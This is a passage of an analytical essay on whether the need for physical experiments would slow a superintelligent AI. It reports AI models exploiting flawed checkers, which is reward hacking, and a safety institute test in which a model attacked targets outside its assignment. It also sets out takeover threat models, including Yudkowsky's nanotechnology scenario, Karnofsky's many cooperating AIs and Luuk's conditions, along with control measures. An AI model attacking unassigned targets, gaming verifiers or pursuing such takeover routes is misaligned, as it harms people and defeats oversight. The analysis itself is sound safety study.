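titotal anticipates the reply that a superintelligence would find better approximations. He answers that no law of nature makes every problem solvable in a practical amount of time. That is true, but nothing shows that the methods of 2006 were close to the limit either, and later work has already overtaken part of his case. In 2023 he wrote that machine learning mostly made calculations faster and could not make them more accurate than the approximations it learned from. In 2025 Microsoft researchers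 described Skala, a neural network that supplies the missing part of the energy formula in density functional theory. They trained it on results from much more expensive wavefunction methods. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, it reached an error of about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists regard as accurate enough to predict laboratory results, and it kept the low cost of the simpler methods.

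Skala was trained mainly on data from other calculations, and an AI with enough processors could produce more such data without experiments. But Skala's main result concerns small molecules, not the band gaps of crystals. Meta's Open Molecules dataset, also from 2025, contains more than 100 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Networks trained on it can imitate those calculations with a tiny fraction of the computation, but they inherit the method's errors.

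### AlphaFold

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the best example of a computer making a slow measurement largely unnecessary. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was less than the width of an atom. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

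AlphaFold learned to do this from measured protein structures, not by solving Schrödinger's equation or simulating how a chain folds. Laboratories had been adding these structures to a public archive since the 1970s, and it held about 170,000 by 2020. AlphaFold also compared the sequences of related proteins from different species, which came from laboratories too. If two parts of the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein.

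Both sides can cite AlphaFold as evidence. People who think experiments are dispensable can point out that AlphaFold has predicted more than a thousand structures for each measured one, although the quality of the predictions varies. Their opponents can answer that without fifty years of measurements, AlphaFold would have had nothing to learn from. The two claims are compatible. A large, consistent archive of past experiments can replace many future experiments of the same kind, but most fields don't have such an archive.

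Researchers also can't learn everything about a protein from its shape. The 2024 version, AlphaFold 3, handles proteins bound to DNA, metals and drug-like molecules, which AlphaFold 2 did not. But it still predicts static structures, while real proteins move. Its developers reported that one group of proteins is open when alone and closed when attached to a partner, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. It also doesn't predict how a change to one protein affects a whole cell, or whether a drug that fits the protein will help a patient.

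These limits keep moving. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, said its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with unfamiliar combinations of proteins and drug-like molecules. It did not publish how the system works, so outsiders could not check the claim properly.

### Chaos and missing facts

In some systems, calculation fails even with the right equations and a computer of any size. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaos, the tendency of some systems to turn tiny differences into large ones. In a chaotic system, the error in a forecast grows roughly as

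error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

where λ is a number that says how fast the system magnifies errors. Suppose that errors double every day and that a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten days. If someone measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely, it lasts twenty, and another thousandfold improvement buys only ten more. Better measurement also has a floor, because quantum mechanics does not allow perfect precision and chaos can eventually magnify even atomic uncertainties.

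Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed forecasts do worse than quoting the historical average for the place. Human behaviour may be another example. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important behaviour unpredictable, though they say nobody has established whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. They accept that a superintelligence might predict averages and patterns better than people do, much as a climate scientist can say that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any given day.

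Limits on prediction keep AI from far surpassing people only if people already predict nearly as well as those limits allow. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human prediction. Weather forecasting has since provided some support for his conclusion. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast, trained on four decades of weather data, beat the leading European forecasting system on most measures for forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

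Chaos is also an awkward argument for experiments, because it limits what experiments can predict too. Nobody can find out next month's weather by running an experiment. It helps to keep observing and updating the forecast, or to build things whose unpredictable details don't matter. The swirls in a water pipe are chaotic, but the tap still delivers a steady flow. An AI building a machine could choose a design like this, but an AI forecasting an election couldn't choose the system it had to predict.

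Calculation also fails when facts about the particular case are missing. In an example from titotal, someone asks for the band gap of a block of silicon. Even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation would not give the answer, because it depends on the block's impurities, its temperature and whether its atoms form a regular crystal. This resembles underdetermination, but the missing facts can often be obtained quickly, and a technician can measure the silicon in an afternoon. An AI therefore needs some contact with the world, but this kind of gap adds little to the argument that it would have to wait for years.

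### Robots that practise in simulation

In robotics, a simulation can be useful even when it is inexact. A robot learning to walk by trial and error on real ground would fall thousands of times, and the training would be slow and expensive. Researchers instead train a neural network in a simulator, where thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. The simulator never matches reality exactly, so they randomly vary the friction, the weight of the robot's parts and the shape of the ground. A network that copes with all these variations has a fair chance of coping with the real world, because the real world is like another variation.

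In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way, and it then walked outdoors through mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which were in the simulator. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that a drone trained mostly in simulation had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The drone outperformed humans at a physical task, although a narrow one on a track it had practised. Kaufmann and colleagues also needed some experimental data, so they recorded real flights and used them to measure and correct the simulator's errors before further training.

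Simulation works in these cases for reasons that don't apply to every problem. The mechanics of legs and propellers is well understood and takes little computation, unlike the behaviour of thousands of interacting electrons. A walking robot also senses its own movements many times a second, so it can correct a bad prediction before it falls over. A design that has to work the first time, with nobody adjusting it, requires a far more accurate model.

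### Nanotechnology without trials

The most disputed test case is a scenario from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. It is a later version of the courier story that Kelly attacked, and in this version the self-assembling machines let the AI overpower humanity. The scenario is frightening largely because it is fast, and it is fast only if every stage works immediately or almost immediately.

titotal divides the plan into five steps, from deceiving the laboratory to coordinating machines across the whole planet, and guesses that the chance of at least one being impossible to calculate in advance is above 99%. He offers this as an impression. The arithmetic of long plans does give it some support. If each of five steps has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 59% chance, and at 50% per step it has about 3%. An AI could improve its odds by trying many variants at once. Ten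 independent plans with a 3% chance each would give about a 27% chance that at least one works. But plans that came from the same faulty simulation would tend to fail together.

A common objection to the sceptics is that engineers often design a complicated circuit on a computer and find that the first copy works. The sceptics answer that earlier engineers had exhaustively measured how the circuit's parts behave, and that nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for a new kind of molecular machine. One attempt to make such parts, described in titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), supports the sceptics. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers began planning factories that would build objects out of diamond-like material, molecule by molecule. One of their studies simulated a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. With a germanium tip, the tool left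 the atoms on the surface in one in five attempts, and with a silicon tip it never did. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation.

Only an experiment could show which simulation was right. The one experimental team in the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the surface in question, so the team would not have been able to see whether the tool had worked. The project, which had hoped to sell working factories by 2030, was small and short of money, so its failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The disagreement between the simulations is better evidence, because it shows how much a prediction about a new device could depend on the choice of approximation.

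*Contra EY* (2022) argues from the history of inventions that an AI would depend on human hands for at least thirty years. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The atomic bomb came forty years after Einstein's first paper on relativity. The essay sets aside faster projects, such as a jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, because they relied on decades of earlier work.

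These intervals are a poor measure of how many experiments an invention needs. For most of the forty years before the bomb, nobody was trying to build one, and nobody knew that uranium nuclei could split until December 1938. One reader of *Contra EY* similarly objected that the intervals include years when interest was low, money was scarce and materials were missing. The reader also argued that an AI could avoid whatever it found hard to predict by building its design from many simple pieces whose behaviour it could calculate.

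Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. He had claimed only that a designer could choose proteins whose folding was unusually easy to predict, but AlphaFold, which was far from a superintelligence, later predicted the structures of natural ones. He thinks the sceptics' reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. His example is a fair warning against assuming that a hard calculation is impossible. But AlphaFold relied on an archive of measured structures, and there is no comparable archive for machines that nobody has built.

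*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the fullest case for the scenario. It argues that machines of this size are possible because living cells already contain motors, transport systems and factories that follow instructions. Evolution produced these machines through small changes, each of which had to be useful when it appeared. A designer who can plan ahead and change many parts together should be able to reach designs that evolution could not, and needs only one that works, even if many fail.

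The same page describes how the physicist Richard Feynman calculated in 1959 that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust, at 100 atoms per bit. He knew from physics and the example of DNA that storage could shrink enormously, and he was right. But the industry needed more than sixty years of trial and error to approach his figure, and a two-terabyte memory card still holds only about a fifty-seventh of those books. Feynman's calculation showed that such storage was possible, but not how to make it. An AI might find the method much sooner than people did, but the example doesn't show that it could do so without trials.

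*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that some trials will be needed, since a first design for something complex and very new "is almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere", but it does not expect the testing phase to be very long. It calls this a best guess and adds that its wider argument about AI does not depend on nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, whose work in the 1980s and 1990s started the discussion of molecular factories, also takes a middle position. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed the main obstacle on the path he proposed in 1981, the difficulty of designing proteins, and that existing software can easily model the machinery he has in mind. He still expects a long chain of developments, with several generations of materials and devices, though he thinks design will be the bottleneck.

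On this evidence, building such technology without experiments looks very unlikely. People still disagree about how many experiments an AI would need, how many it could run at once, and how long each would take. The estimates of thirty years of tinkering and of a short testing phase are not based on counts of actual experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposes a better method in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*. It suggests making explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies are running and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop a specific technology. Epoch AI says almost nobody is doing this.

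## Which abilities can pass human level without physical experiments?

Some abilities need no laboratory, because a computer can both produce an answer and test it. For example, it can run tests on a program or determine the result of a chess game. In fields like these, an AI can practise far faster than any person and can keep improving after it surpasses the best human.

### Practising against a verifier

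Suppose developers want to train a model to prove theorems. The usual verifier is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in steps so small that a computer can check each one. The developers give the model a statement, and it writes perhaps a thousand attempted proofs. Lean rejects every attempt with a faulty step, so nobody has to know a proof in advance or read the failed attempts. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the accepted proofs more probable, and the developers repeat the process with new statements.

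The verifier makes even rare successes useful. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being correct, then

chance of at least one correct proof in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of finding a proof within a thousand attempts. A verifier identifies the correct proof, so nobody has to search for it among the wrong ones, and the proof becomes a training example. If training then raises the success rate to one in a hundred, a hundred attempts give about the same chance. The process stalls if the success rate is so low that no attempt ever succeeds, so developers start with easier statements.

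Polu, Han and Sutskever, then at OpenAI, trained a model this way in 2022. They added each proof it found to its training data, which helped it prove harder statements. It solved 41% of a standard set of competition problems, compared with the previous best of 29%.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is the best-known case of ability gained from rules and practice alone. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by starting from random moves and playing only against itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had started from databases of recorded games.

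Its network takes a position and gives a probability p for each legal move, together with an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program explores several hundred continuations and uses them to work out better move probabilities, π. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

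The first term is large if the network poorly predicted who would win. The second is large if the network gave low probabilities to moves that the search rated highly. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. As the network improves, it gives the search better starting guesses, so the search finds better moves for the network to imitate.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program already much stronger than any human, after four hours of training. AlphaZero played 44 million games in about nine hours. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need 5,000 years to play that many. Critics said the settings of the first match handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero later won a fairer match of 1,000 games,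 with 155 wins and 6 losses.

During play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. *Think Twice*, the early reply to Kelly, supposed that a better mind could learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. AlphaZero's more selective search is something like an example, but it needed 44 million training games to learn how to judge positions.

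The rules also gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator, since it could use them to work out exactly what position followed any move and who had won. Biologists have no such rules for a cell, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about how fast an AI could learn biology.

### Mathematics in 2026

Around 2021, OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Mint says models later improved partly because mathematical answers are right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes.

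AI scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark rose quickly. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set of 43 problems. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the original set had 50 problems and Epoch AI later corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to solve, they would account for only a small part of the rise.

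Open problems are harder, since nobody knows the answer or whether current methods could find it. The FrontierMath Erdős set is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the set's 68 problems within a fixed budget.

An unreleased OpenAI model then did much better on a different collection. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August 2026, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 September it announced that the model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to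 find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that OpenAI used about ten thousand cooperating copies of the model.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same model, on 372 groups of problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. They also report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

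The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on roughly 9% of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to publish the failures too. They would help outsiders see which kinds of problem the model cannot solve.

### Has anyone checked the proofs?

The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had an error in a plus or minus sign and the other two relied on the faulty argument. The company revised fourteen more. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in advanced mathematics.

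By their count, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, perhaps because of a different counting method. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

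The best-checked major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on one line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker statement, that none lies beyond 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake about what it means. Another claimed result solves a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has solutions in fractions. By contrast, that solution depends on two other unconfirmed manuscripts in the collection.

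Nobody appears to have reviewed the whole collection by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of it to be correct or fixable, with some errors that may be serious. He worries most about the part without Lean proofs.

Lean can show that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

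Outside experts did make such a check on a later result. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists compared the formal statement with the real problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* also quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who thinks the result is unlikely to change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments.

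The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the obstacle was a shortage of skilled mathematicians, which running more copies of an AI can relieve. Unlike AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game, the model built on existing mathematics, but it needed no new measurements.

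On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but cannot be calculated efficiently. Three independently written proof checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, though Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians. OpenAI's claims a day later included a faster method for multiplying two large tables of numbers and a proof that no method's workload can grow more slowly as the tables get larger. Computers do such multiplications constantly, including when they train AI, but whether the method saves any time will depend on how it runs on real hardware.

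AI has also made formal checking much faster. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and by November the company said it could do this in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a start-up, also translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts were satisfied with both companies' work, whereas Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks had been full of errors.

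### Where the loop weakens

A training algorithm gets much less feedback in a field without a verifier. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that required complete written arguments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". Translation into Lean has since made correctness easier to establish, but Lean cannot check whether a theorem is interesting or its explanation is understandable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have rejected it.

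A proof checker also cannot determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

A flawed verifier can be worse than none, because it rewards mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then

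share of accepted answers that are correct = p / [p + f(1 − p)]

If f is 1%, the result depends heavily on how hard the problem is:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

On the hardest problems, nearly every answer that passes the checker is wrong, so training on those answers would teach the model to exploit the checker's errors. Lean's logical checks almost never accept an invalid proof, which makes f tiny, but if a problem is badly translated into Lean, a valid proof can establish the wrong statement. Ordinary software tests are much weaker. If a programmer tests a sorting program on only three lists, a model can pass by memorising the three sorted lists.

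The third difficulty arises when an AI acts on a real system that it cannot fully see. Computer security looks ideal for the training loop, since an attempt to gain access either succeeds or fails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured such skills in simulations. In September 2026 it reported that pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Because nobody had asked for the attack, these scores reflect both the models' ability and their inclination to attack.

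A real network differs from a simulated one because the attacker doesn't know exactly how its owners have set it up or who is watching. An AI can practise on copies of common software, but it can learn some facts about a particular organisation only by interacting with it. The owners may notice a failed attempt and change the system, whereas AlphaZero could lose a million games without the game changing. These interactions are experiments, even though they take place outside a laboratory, and defenders can slow them down.

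### Would a catastrophe need new physical science?

Many forecasts of disaster include some new technology, like the tiny machines in the courier story. If a disaster required such a technology, the experimental bottleneck would give people time to respond. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates the cases in which it does from those in which it does not. Hendrik Luuk works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, and he thinks the bottleneck is real. He breaks the usual story of a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

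1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already (2a) or lacks some of it (2b).
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly (3a) or slowly (3b).
4. It turns its knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe, quickly (4a) or slowly (4b).
5. The knowledge and control together are enough to make it capable of causing the catastrophe.
6. It misuses this capability quickly (6a), eventually (6b) or never (6c).

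By "quickly" Luuk means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and by "slowly" he means over months or years. A fast catastrophe follows if

1 and [2a or (2b and 3a)] and 4a and 5 and 6a

The part in square brackets is where the need for experiments matters. An AI can satisfy it by already knowing enough or by learning the rest quickly, and this leads to three routes:

| Route | What the AI still has to learn | Do slow physical experiments block it? |
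|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge suffices | Little or nothing | No |
| Purely digital escalation | Things it can test on computers | No |
| Physical innovation | Things it can test only in the physical world | Yes, within Luuk's time limit of about two weeks |

The existing-knowledge route relies on something that already exists and could cause a catastrophe, so the AI only has to get past the barriers around it. The digital route lets the AI learn by trial and error at computer speed and gain control through computers. Only the physical innovation route requires the AI to wait for a material to form or an organism to grow.

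Luuk also considers whether an AI could avoid the wait on that last route by reasoning alone. He answers with the example of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. He accepts mathematics as an exception, but adds that a theorem gives no control over the physical world until somebody uses it to build something.

Luuk's six conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary for a catastrophe in general. An AI that needed three years of experiments would fail condition 3a but might still do terrible harm in the fourth year. Luuk notes that his conditions don't cover slower routes or accidents.

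### Many AIs of ordinary ability

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, had already argued that a catastrophe might not require superintelligence. In "AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined", a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AIs with roughly human skills want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, and he leaves their reasons for elsewhere.

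His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run many copies:

copies running for a year = training computation / (computation per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10^30 calculations and each copy needs 10^14 a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, which he compares with 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

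The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy needed a thousand times more computation, perhaps because it reasoned at length before acting, there would be about 300,000 copies. That would still be a large organisation, but no longer be comparable in size to a country's workforce.

Karnofsky then describes how such a population might gain power by ordinary means. It could acquire property through human allies, protect its computers from being switched off, and perhaps take over machinery that people had already connected to AI. He mentions new weapons, which would probably need physical work, but his argument doesn't depend on inventing them. Factories already know how to make robots and military equipment, so the AIs' problem would be obtaining enough of them. Building more factories would also take time, but because of construction and supplies rather than missing scientific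 knowledge.

This scenario falls outside Luuk's chain, because it has no superintelligence and could take years. But it fits another part of his theory, that an agent can have great impact without high intelligence if it has reliable procedures and the power to carry them out. Karnofsky's AIs would have the procedures from the start, in books and manuals.

### Luuk's reply about control

Luuk responds that if the necessary knowledge already exists, people should pay even more attention to what AI can control. Knowing how a dangerous system works does not give an AI permission to operate it. Designers can require several people to approve an action, or require someone to turn a physical key. He recommends adding such steps to digital systems too, which would restore delays that computers had removed. He calls this putting "physics in the loop". He expects the same measures to limit what an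 AI could gain by persuading one person.

Luuk's conclusion that control matters most follows partly from his definitions. He counts information as existing knowledge only if the AI can read it with the access it was first given, and he treats breaking into a database as a gain in control. Someone who classed stolen information as new knowledge would describe the same break-in as fast learning. Secure access would prevent the break-in under either description.

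The harder objection is that a superintelligence would find a flaw in any complex system. Luuk concedes that if this were true, restricting what the AI controls would be futile, and safety would depend on whether the AI wanted to misuse its abilities. He answers that the AI would have to find the flaw, obtain the means to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that how hard this is depends on the system. He also admits that companies have commercial reasons to give AI wide access and to remove approval steps that slow it down. Karnofsky expects much the same. In his main scenario, people run huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable.

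## Is AI research itself limited by experiments?

OpenAI's theorem-proving model did its mathematics without a laboratory, but the people who built it relied on experiments. AI researchers have little theory for predicting whether a change to a model will improve it, so they run experiments on computers, as biologists do with mice and physicists do with colliders.

But AI experiments don't have to wait for cells to grow. If AI can build better AI through these experiments, it could become far more capable before it needs laboratory work with cells and chemicals. A drug trial would still take years, but a much better researcher might have designed it. Physical experiments would then start to limit progress later than Kelly supposed.

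### Computing power as the laboratory

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks of a new way to adjust a network's values during training. She trains two small models on the same text, one with the old method and one with the new, and compares their predictions on text that neither has seen. If the new method does better, she tries it on models ten times larger, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. When the company trains the model it plans to release, it uses only the few ideas that pass such tests.

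Experiments can use far more computing power than training the released models does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a public product.

An AI can run AI experiments without human hands, since it can start a training run and read the result itself. Many AI researchers could also work at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day.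 Chan and colleagues assume that an AI as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so it is reasonable to consider a thousandfold increase in researchers. But the number of computers would not grow with the number of researchers, and every processor running an AI researcher can't be used for experiments.

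### A thousand times the researchers

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. One common version is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on computing power. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution:

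σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If σ is high, extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computers, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but if it is low, they mostly wait for a free machine. At σ = 1, the formula takes a different form, Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose a = 0.5, K stays at 1, and L rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2.

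| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

In the last column, even infinitely many researchers could not raise output above 2. Doubling the computing power would raise that ceiling to 4.

The table leaves out the feedback loop behind the idea of an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would let the same processors run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025) add this loop to the formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, holding computing power fixed. They find that if σ is above 1, the loop can produce an explosion, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the ceiling prevents an explosion unless each discovery makes the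 next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception fairly implausible.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Only DeepMind's data cover the whole period. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research.

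The method relies on changes in relative prices. When computing becomes cheaper compared with staff, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more computing per employee, and it will shift further if the two are easy to swap. In symbols,

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58. At that value, a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing would lead a company to use about six times as much computing per employee. It would also put AI research well on the side where an explosion is possible.

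They then estimated a second version that accounted for the growth of AI models. To learn something about the best current model, researchers may need to run an experiment nearly as large as that model, and the best models have grown enormously. The second version therefore measured the number of experiments of that size a company could run, rather than the raw amount of computing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

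The same history supports both answers because computing became much cheaper while frontier-size experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the relevant price is that of computing, they were replacing labour with something cheaper. If it is the price of a frontier-size experiment, they kept buying as the price rose, presumably because they could not do without those experiments.

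Whitfill and Wu could not settle which version is right. They had better data for the first, but if it were correct, the estimate should not have changed when they accounted for model size, and it changed completely. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. A different method gave a σ of 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

The weakest figure is the amount of computing used for experiments, which the companies did not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that is nine times the computing used for final runs, though the two figures may define research differently. An error of the same size every year would not affect the results, since the method uses only changes.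 But a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, so the second version has almost no information about the input it is meant to study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate "could be badly wrong".

A company could get a better answer by randomly giving some teams extra staff and others extra computing, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

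### Getting more from each experiment

People who expect an intelligence explosion answer that researchers would change their experiments if computing became scarce, most obviously by making them smaller. Researchers already train a series of small models, plot their errors against the computing each one used, and extend the curve to predict how a much larger model will do. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-sized test.

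Companies already save a great deal this way, so only continued further improvements would raise the ceiling. Small tests can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains with a lot of computing but fairly small ones with little. Someone who tested it only at a small scale might have passed it over.

Better judgement about which experiments to run would help too. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview version of its AI model, Claude, made better decisions in AI research than the company's own researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

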